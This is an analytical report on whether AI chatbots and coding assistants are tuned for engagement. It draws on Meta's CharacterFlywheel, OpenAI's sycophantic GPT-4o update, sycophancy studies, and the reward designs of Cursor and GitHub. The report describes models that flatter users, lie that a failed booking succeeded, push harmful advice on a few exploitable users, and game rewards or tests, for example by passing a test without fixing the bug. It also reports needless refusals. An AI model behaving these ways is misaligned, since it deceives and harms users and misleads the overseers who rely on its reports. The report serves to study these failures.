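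Training a model to earn hearts might still bring people back. Han and colleagues found that when new users gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who already like a product probably give more hearts and return more often, so the hearts may not have caused the return visits. Han and colleagues warn that training on retention directly is harder, because it is a long-term signal and difficult to predict from particular responses. If a user comes back on Thursday, it is hard to tell which of Monday's replies contributed.

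Rewarding longer conversations would favour responses that leave work unfinished or offer further help. It would also favour some failures, since a developer whose login test still fails is likely to send another message.

Researchers also use "engagement" for targets that have little to do with how much people use a product. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores a conversation by how it ends. In emotional support, the reward depends on whether the user has fully expressed their negative thoughts and feelings. In a charity appeal, it depends on how much of a possible $2 the user agrees to give. The donation is the persuader's goal and may not be the user's, so rewarding an outcome does not necessarily serve the user's goals.

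### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement openly and on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations and had raters rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. It trained reward models on these rankings, used those models to tune the chatbot, and ran week-long A/B tests on the released versions.

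The team tracked breadth, the average share of periods in the test week in which a person used the product, and depth, the amount of use among people who used it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than one trained on older prompts. Some of the gains also came from features. Breadth rose by 1.7% when users could ask a character for pictures, and by another 2.1% in the next version, whose characters also sent pictures unprompted.

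Version 12 learned to raise its reward scores, partly by using far more emojis, but engagement depth among real users fell by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign of overfitting and aim for about 60%. This helps prevent training from raising reward scores without raising engagement, but it doesn't protect users when more engagement is against their interests.

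The side effects were mixed. Needless refusals on user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies became rarer. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. People plausibly used the product more partly because of these improvements. But version 7 did worse than the Llama model it was built from, scoring 66.6% against 86.0% on a test of short programming problems and 50.5% against 68.0% on hard mathematics. Version 7 predates the launch, so optimisation on large-scale public traffic can't have caused those losses, though heavy specialisation in social chat might have been enough to cause them.

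Despite their aim, Nie and colleagues left users' reactions out of the reinforcement learning reward. They built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, but used them only to help choose examples for an earlier training stage. One reason was that people give thumbs-ups to final answers but rarely to clarifying questions, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to answer at length when it should ask a question. Another was that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, alongside thanks and compliments, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

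Correcting the reward doesn't always stop the behaviour, either. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The chatbot's emoji use still rose from an average of 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team now cleans up the training prompts too.

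CharacterFlywheel is strong evidence that a company can increase engagement by training for it, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users benefited. People open a social chatbot to chat, so some of the extra use may be what they wanted. Extra use would be harder to defend in a debugging session, where the user wants to fix a bug.

### How much do people reward flattery?

The five-point preference in the login example was invented, but researchers have looked for such a preference in real data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They then examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset Anthropic had used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better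 matched the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the user's mistake above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Training on these scores made some kinds of sycophancy worse and others better.

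Shapira and colleagues explain why the effects would be mixed. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidate replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. Optimisation amplifies the reward model's existing bias in either direction, so the same training can make a model less sycophantic on most questions and more sycophantic on the rest.

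Work from late 2026 suggests that raters' preference for agreeable replies is weaker, and depends more on circumstances, than many people had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human ratings. It also measured how much more often the winning reply was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on replies. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right.

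The results differed when users made false claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned against it by 2.3 points. A company that trains on its own users' feedback would probably see results closer to Chatbot Arena's, since the voters there are ordinary users choosing the reply they like.

The more serious revision is that sycophancy may arise mostly before models are trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons,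 by 4.2 percentage points on average. For one model, OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came later, from reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers.

This weakens any argument that a chatbot's sycophancy shows its company was chasing approval, but it doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause. The three models are small, and larger, preference-trained models wrote many of the example answers, which could have introduced flattery. Yang and colleagues also studied fixed preference datasets, whereas a company that retrains on live user reactions repeats the pressure with every cycle. These limitations are reasons for doubt, but they aren't evidence that preference training was the main cause.

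### When only a few users are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well.

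In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. Similarly, a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug and doesn't read its output might not notice that the fix failed.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then varied the share of users who would reward a chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2% would, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users, whom it could recognise from their background descriptions, and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored no worse than the model it started from. When the researchers had such a model write out its reasoning before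 replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who searched the reasoning for an intention to win approval would usually not have found one.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in shipped products. It does show that the training method can produce such targeting when a small group of users rewards it, and ratings averaged over all users would be a poor way to detect it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which models trained on conversations preferred by biased simulated users consistently became less honest.

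### Raters, penalties and longer horizons

People who build these systems often respond that companies can solve most of the problem by choosing good raters and adding explicit penalties to what they reward. Some evidence supports this. Community Alignment shows almost no preference for agreement, which suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people who hold a mistaken belief will like a reply that agrees with it. Independent raters would break that link, though nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly.

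Independent raters can be unreliable too. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowd-workers judged replies to someone else's misconception, yet they still became less reliable at choosing the truthful reply as the misconceptions got harder. Companies often check quality by comparing raters with one another, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of quality. Replacing them with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with judges that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more undeserved agreement, although the researchers had picked values likely to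 have this effect.

A penalty works neatly in the login example. Subtract 0.2 from the score of every flattering reply and the gap disappears, so the share of flattery stays at 20% however strong the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. The paper doesn't test the formula in a full training run, but it cites earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. The method depends on a reliable detector, because if the detector misses subtle flattery, training will favour that kind.

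General restraints also have drawbacks. The KL penalty limits every change, good or bad. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites work in which it reduced misaligned behaviour but made the model perform worse. Han and colleagues had some success with lowering the weight on approval. Their moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, and it didn't fall into repeated goodbyes.

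Williams and colleagues' attempts to repair their chatbots helped less than they expected. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the models' scores on standard tests. Having another model veto bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

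Rewarding long-term benefit is the proposal with the least evidence. None of these experiments trained a model on how its users were doing weeks later. CharacterFlywheel's A/B tests each lasted seven days, and Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as signals to try next. Cursor, which trains on live use of its coding assistant, can check whether code survives in a project. A social chatbot produces nothing comparable to check, so its developers would have to wait long enough to get a meaningful answer, then ask users whether they were glad of the time they spent.

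## Have general-purpose chatbots been tuned for engagement?

For most general-purpose chatbots, outsiders can only measure how the models behave. The exception is OpenAI, which has published an account of one ChatGPT update that went badly wrong, and whose staff have told reporters how the company trains its models and decides which ones to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. According to OpenAI, they included changes to ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says it didn't intend this result, which is similar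 to what happened to the invented replies about the login bug when the weight moved from correctness to liking.

The update then went through the usual checks. It did well on test sets covering skills such as maths, coding and chat. In a small A/B test, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, as they do before each release, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. But OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it. Despite the testers' doubts, the company launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it called wrong a week later.

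OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI itself says it trained the model on approval and released it because test users approved. It says less about engagement. "Usage patterns" could mean return visits, conversation length or something else, and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave them.

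It has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good, and has added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

### A version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

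Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had recognised the problem before the launch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

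HH won on both user preference and daily return, so OpenAI's choice of it doesn't show which mattered more to the company. A choice between a version users preferred and one they returned to more often would be more revealing. The result also doesn't show that flattery brought people back. The update changed ChatGPT's memory too, and users have a good reason to return to a chatbot that remembers their projects.

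Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it at all. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

The rollback didn't remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. On that account, OpenAI kept a sycophantic model for its capabilities, not to increase engagement.

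GG remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but they can't show how much of it came from the April update or from training on users' reactions.

### "Better use of user signals"

User feedback had shaped GPT-4o well before HH. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that relying on this feedback had significantly raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, rather than a small but statistically significant one.

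According to people involved in the training cited in the Journal's article, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices, an approach known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers still used these signals in later updates, after some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

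A rise in daily users without much gain in capability could mean that OpenAI made the model more pleasant but no more useful. It could also mean that the answers became clearer or better organised, which a reasoning test doesn't measure. In either case, LUPO rewarded the response that someone liked better at the time, and return visits followed. The name, the "wow" bump and the warnings all come from unnamed people, none of whom gave a figure for the increase.

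Altman's later instructions are better documented, because the reporters quote his memo. In December 2025, with Google catching up, he declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He wanted them to improve it partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues take this to include one-click feedback from ordinary users, rather than professional evaluations. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now benefit from it.

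This makes it harder to treat everything OpenAI did as an accident. In April 2025 the company could plausibly say it hadn't foreseen what an extra reward signal would do. By December it knew that such signals could raise daily use but also make a model dangerously agreeable. Using them again might still be reasonable if the new tests for sycophancy worked. The memo records what Altman asked for, but we can't tell from it alone how the later models behaved.

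### Time spent and return visits

In August 2025, between the rollback and the code red, OpenAI wrote that its goal was to help people use their attention well, not to hold it. It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, though it still tracks return visits. It also said it had changed how it used feedback after the GPT-4o episode and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness.

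Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This goal doesn't contradict the August statement, which rules out a different engagement target. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot three days a week, so about 429 use it on an average day. The company could raise that figure by 5%, to 450, by attracting 50 more people with the same habits or by getting the original 1,000 to use it 3.15 days a week. Time spent could fall in either case if visits became shorter. But return visits are a form of engagement under the definition used here, so OpenAI did set an engagement target.

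OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended return visits, telling the Times they were a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This argument is reasonable when applied to someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters or fix a spreadsheet and could easily switch to Google's Gemini.

Daily use is less convincing evidence that a chatbot helps people who have become emotionally attached to it, since attachment also brings them back. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. Harm to that many people would matter a great deal, but they are such a small share of users that the number of daily users would be much the same whether ChatGPT was helping or harming them.

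Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, their heavy use was poor evidence that ChatGPT was meeting their needs.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, became the default in August 2025. It validated people less and pushed back on delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. A company that cared only about engagement would probably not have made its model less validating. But the October message to staff also said that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI soon let people choose a friendlier personality. OpenAI seems to have accepted some loss of appeal for the sake of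 safety, then tried to make the model more appealing again. Letting adults choose the tone may well serve their goals, but OpenAI introduced the choice while it was trying to increase daily use.

### Does flattery bring people back?

HH's A/B test recorded what people did but mixed several changes together, whereas an experiment can isolate sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was by giving 11 models descriptions of actions people had taken or were considering. The models endorsed the users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

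The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to be either supportive or critical of what the person had done.

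An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives more detailed results. People who used the supportive chatbot in the live experiment rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its responses 9% higher and trusted it 8% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust. They rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions in future.

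The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although they had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have disliked being condemned for something that wasn't clearly their fault. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that weighed both sides, which might have been just as popular as the flattering one.

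The first imagined-conflict experiment partly answers this objection. Its critical reply matched the majority view on the forum, so the criticism was fairer, yet the gap in willingness to return was again 13%. People seem to prefer support even when they don't deserve it.

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but their data only cover what people said they would do after a single reply or conversation. Someone might enjoy being told they were right and still not return to the app. The HH result makes the claim more plausible, since real users did come back more often to a sycophantic version, but that version also differed in other ways, so the flattery may not have been the cause. OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning users to versions that differ only in how much they flatter, though that would be hard to justify now that the company knows the risks.

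The experiments don't show that any company tuned a model to bring people back.

### Replies that end with a teaser

In 2026, critics of ChatGPT turned to a smaller issue, the teaser ending, in which the chatbot answers the question and then hints at something interesting that it will explain if asked. OpenAI's launch page for a model released that March, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), contains a good example. Asked about the biggest signing of the baseball offseason, the new model gives a long answer and then offers to explain why the offseason felt quieter than expected, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase".

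OpenAI designed this model partly to fix its predecessor's tone, after users complained of needless refusals, preachy warnings and phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The company says the new model has fewer of these, and fewer "dead ends" that interrupt a conversation. It compares the old and new models on four requests. Both models end their replies to the same three requests by inviting another message. Their replies to the fourth are poems, which don't end this way. OpenAI presented the new model's replies as improvements, so it evidently didn't find their endings embarrassing at the time.

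Some invitations to reply are necessary questions rather than teasers. One user in the examples asks for help calculating the path of an arrow, and the model ends by asking for the distance and the type of bow, which it needs to finish the calculation. A reasonable test is whether the user has to reply to get what they asked for. The baseball fan already has an answer, and the model could have added the extra point in a sentence if it mattered.

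The teaser is consistent with tuning for longer conversations, but it could have other causes. Raters may like offers of further help because they make a reply look thorough, and a model can also learn to make them from example answers. Training on approval doesn't always have this effect, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT's break reminder to help people stop, but its wording is odd. Users see a question about whether this is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Those who want to leave have to work out that the second button is probably meant for them.

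### Counting hooks from outside

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts intended to provoke manipulative behaviour. One of its six categories is called user retention, which models showed in 77% of conversations on average. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, and was 84% for GPT-4o.

These figures are less damning than they sound. In DarkBench, "user retention" means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, not whether anyone came back. The prompts also ask for friendship. In one, a person who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to says they could really use a friend, even if only through text. A model that responds warmly might be manipulating this person, or it might be doing what they asked.

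Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' replies alone can't establish that. The researchers do find that models from the same company behave alike, which suggests that the company's data or training influences this behaviour. The influence could be deliberate or a side effect of another choice. All 14 models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

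*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is more useful because it starts from real messages to ChatGPT and covers models released as late as September. Its researchers searched millions of conversations for casual messages that had drawn unwanted social behaviour, including flattery, claims to have feelings and engagement hooks. They kept 322 and added 647 rewritten messages that people had trouble telling from real ones. Each of 26 models answered every message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

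Claude, the judge, found engagement hooks in 49.3% of the answers it checked for them. GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same answers. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because in a small comparison with human annotators, Claude agreed with them about hooks 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. The humans agreed with one another 95% of the time.

The researchers tested only messages that had already drawn a hook from at least one model, so the 49.3% figure doesn't mean that half of all chatbot replies contain one. Their checklist also includes phrases such as "feel free to reach out anytime", which many people write to be polite, not to prolong a conversation. When the researchers rephrased messages slightly, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons.

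Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all three judges the researchers tried ranked the models in nearly the same order. The table shows the share of checks that some of the models failed, across hooks and the other eight kinds of behaviour combined. The last column comes from 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one was not.

| Model | Released | Opening message | Longer conversations |
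|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% | 20.1% |

OpenAI's failure rate on opening messages fell by about half between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. If the company made more use of user signals after December 2025, it did so without making its models worse on this test. The developers could have trained the September models on the opening messages, which had been public since May. But the researchers kept the longer conversations private, and the four September models ranked in the same order on those as on the opening messages.

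Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of any model, both for engagement hooks and for all checks combined. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, had the highest combined rate, at 67.3%. Grok 4.7's low rate is the opposite of what one would expect from incentives alone, because Grok's maker belongs to the same company as the social network X, which sells advertising. The best and worst models' rates for hooks differed by more than 50 percentage points. Developers can evidently build a capable chatbot that uses few hooks.

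Most of the trouble may arise over several replies rather than in a single one. When the researchers looked for ChatGPT conversations that went wrong only after the first reply, hooks were the most common problem they confirmed (126 of 273). Longer conversations give a model more chances to add a hook, but also more reason to suggest a next step that the user might want.

The researchers also queried the models directly, without ChatGPT's system prompt or its memory of earlier conversations, both of which can change how it responds. They removed programming requests from the data, so a low score doesn't show how the same model behaves when someone asks it to fix a login test.

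## What are coding assistants trained to maximise?

Companies train coding assistants mainly to write code that works, and then to make changes that developers keep and don't complain about. The training methods that Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI have published don't reward a model for longer sessions or return visits. But the companies keep some details secret. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, declined to say what reward signal the company uses for its coding model, Composer.

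Much of the evidence comes from Cursor, because it has published unusually detailed accounts of its training. It wrote them before SpaceX bought the company, and may train its models differently now.

### Sixteen attempts at one bug

Most of the training takes place without any users. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor gives the model a coding task in a copy of a real project, where the model can read files, edit code and run commands as it would in the product. Cursor then scores the result for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice.

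The model attempts the same task many times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for the training, gave 16 and 128 attempts as examples in the podcast. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the login bug. Twelve pass the test and score 1, and four fail and score 0. The average score is 0.75, so each passing attempt is 0.25 above average and each failing attempt is 0.75 below. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these gaps.

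Code suits this kind of training because a computer can run it. The login test passes or fails regardless of how politely the model explains its fix, and a company can repeat it thousands of times without asking anyone's opinion. If someone asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend, no test can settle whether the advice was good, so the company has to rely on people's reactions. A coding project's history also shows whether anyone later changed the assistant's lines.

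Companies can also generate new tasks automatically. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, the model has to rebuild it, and the project's existing tests check whether it succeeded. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes similar training for a version of GPT-5 built for Codex, using real-world coding tasks to train it to follow instructions precisely, run tests repeatedly until they passed, and match the style people prefer in pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review).

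### A penalty for effort

Cursor also subtracts points when the model does more work than a task needs. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the amount of text the model reads and writes with the number of tools it uses and steps it takes. Cursor chooses k and q, which determine how quickly the penalty levels off. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 points to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. The penalty for extra effort is therefore larger on a simple fix than on a long job, where a few more steps matter less to the person waiting.

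This is nearly the opposite of training for engagement. Cursor has a financial reason to do this too, since it pays for the computing when subscribers use Composer within their allowance. But the penalty covers the model's work on one task, so it wouldn't include the extra messages a real developer might have to send after a short, inadequate reply. Cursor also penalises the model for starting a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Unfinished items could give a developer a reason to send another message.

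### A passing test can hide the bug

An agent could make the login test pass by keeping every customer logged in for an extra day. The code would still compare times in two different time zones, but the test would no longer detect the error. Tests check only what someone thought to include, and agents sometimes pass them without doing the intended work. Composer 2.5, for instance, recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

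Real requests also leave out a lot of detail. Cursor built its own test suite, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions. The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used benchmarks. When a short request calls for that much code, a model can produce something that works but isn't what the developer wanted. Benchmark tests may also be wrong. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, cites OpenAI's finding that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems in one popular benchmark had flawed tests.

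Maintainability is even harder to test. Cognition's *SWE-1*, which introduced a family of models for the Windsurf editor, points out that there are many ways to make a feature work today but far fewer that developers can build on for years. Companies try to compensate with other checks. Cursor tests its models on code quality, ambiguous requests, and questions they should answer without editing anything. For its later SWE-1.5 model, Cognition relied heavily on its own staff's use of the product to tune aspects of the experience that general reward functions couldn't capture. None of these checks measures whether the developer understands the result.

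### Cursor Tab's 25% threshold

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, learns from live users. Whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, a small model predicts the next edit and may show it, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next one within two hours.

The reward has to discourage bad suggestions as well as encourage good ones. Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

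0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only then. A company can set any other threshold t by giving 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t. The choice of t reflects how annoying the company thinks an unwanted suggestion is. At 25%, the reward for one accepted suggestion offsets the penalties for three rejected ones.

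To see the effect of other rewards, suppose the model could make 100 suggestions in an hour. The probability that the developer would accept is 60% for 40 of them, 30% for another 30, and 10% for the remaining 30.

| What the company rewards | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances, with no penalty for rejections | 100 | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Jain's example | 70 | 33 | 37 | 47% |
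| Highest possible accept rate | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |

If the company wanted people to use the feature as much as possible, it would leave out the penalty. That would produce three more accepted suggestions than Jain's reward, but also 27 more unwanted ones. If the company instead rewarded only a high accept rate, the model would hold back nine suggestions that the developer would have accepted.

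Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. It accounts for the size of each suggestion and for the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there. Jain doesn't give the formula or the threshold the company chose.

The company must also decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer still reading a long suggestion after ten seconds would therefore be recorded as rejecting it.

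Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 30% of them, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487. This fits an attempt to interrupt people less much better than an attempt to make them use the feature more. The company may also have benefited, since people are less likely to switch off a tool that doesn't annoy them.

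### GitHub moves away from the accept rate

GitHub once had evidence in favour of using the accept rate. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with their usage records. They averaged each person's answers to 12 questions about productivity and compared this score with dozens of usage measures. At the time, developers accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw.

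The accept rate was the best predictor of how productive developers felt, with a correlation of 0.24. It did better than measures of whether the accepted code was still there after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes or ten minutes. But that correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation between developers. The survey also didn't measure how much they finished, and Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 25 participants that found no significant correlation between survey answers and the time taken to complete tasks. They recommended the accept rate only for rough monitoring, alongside other measures.

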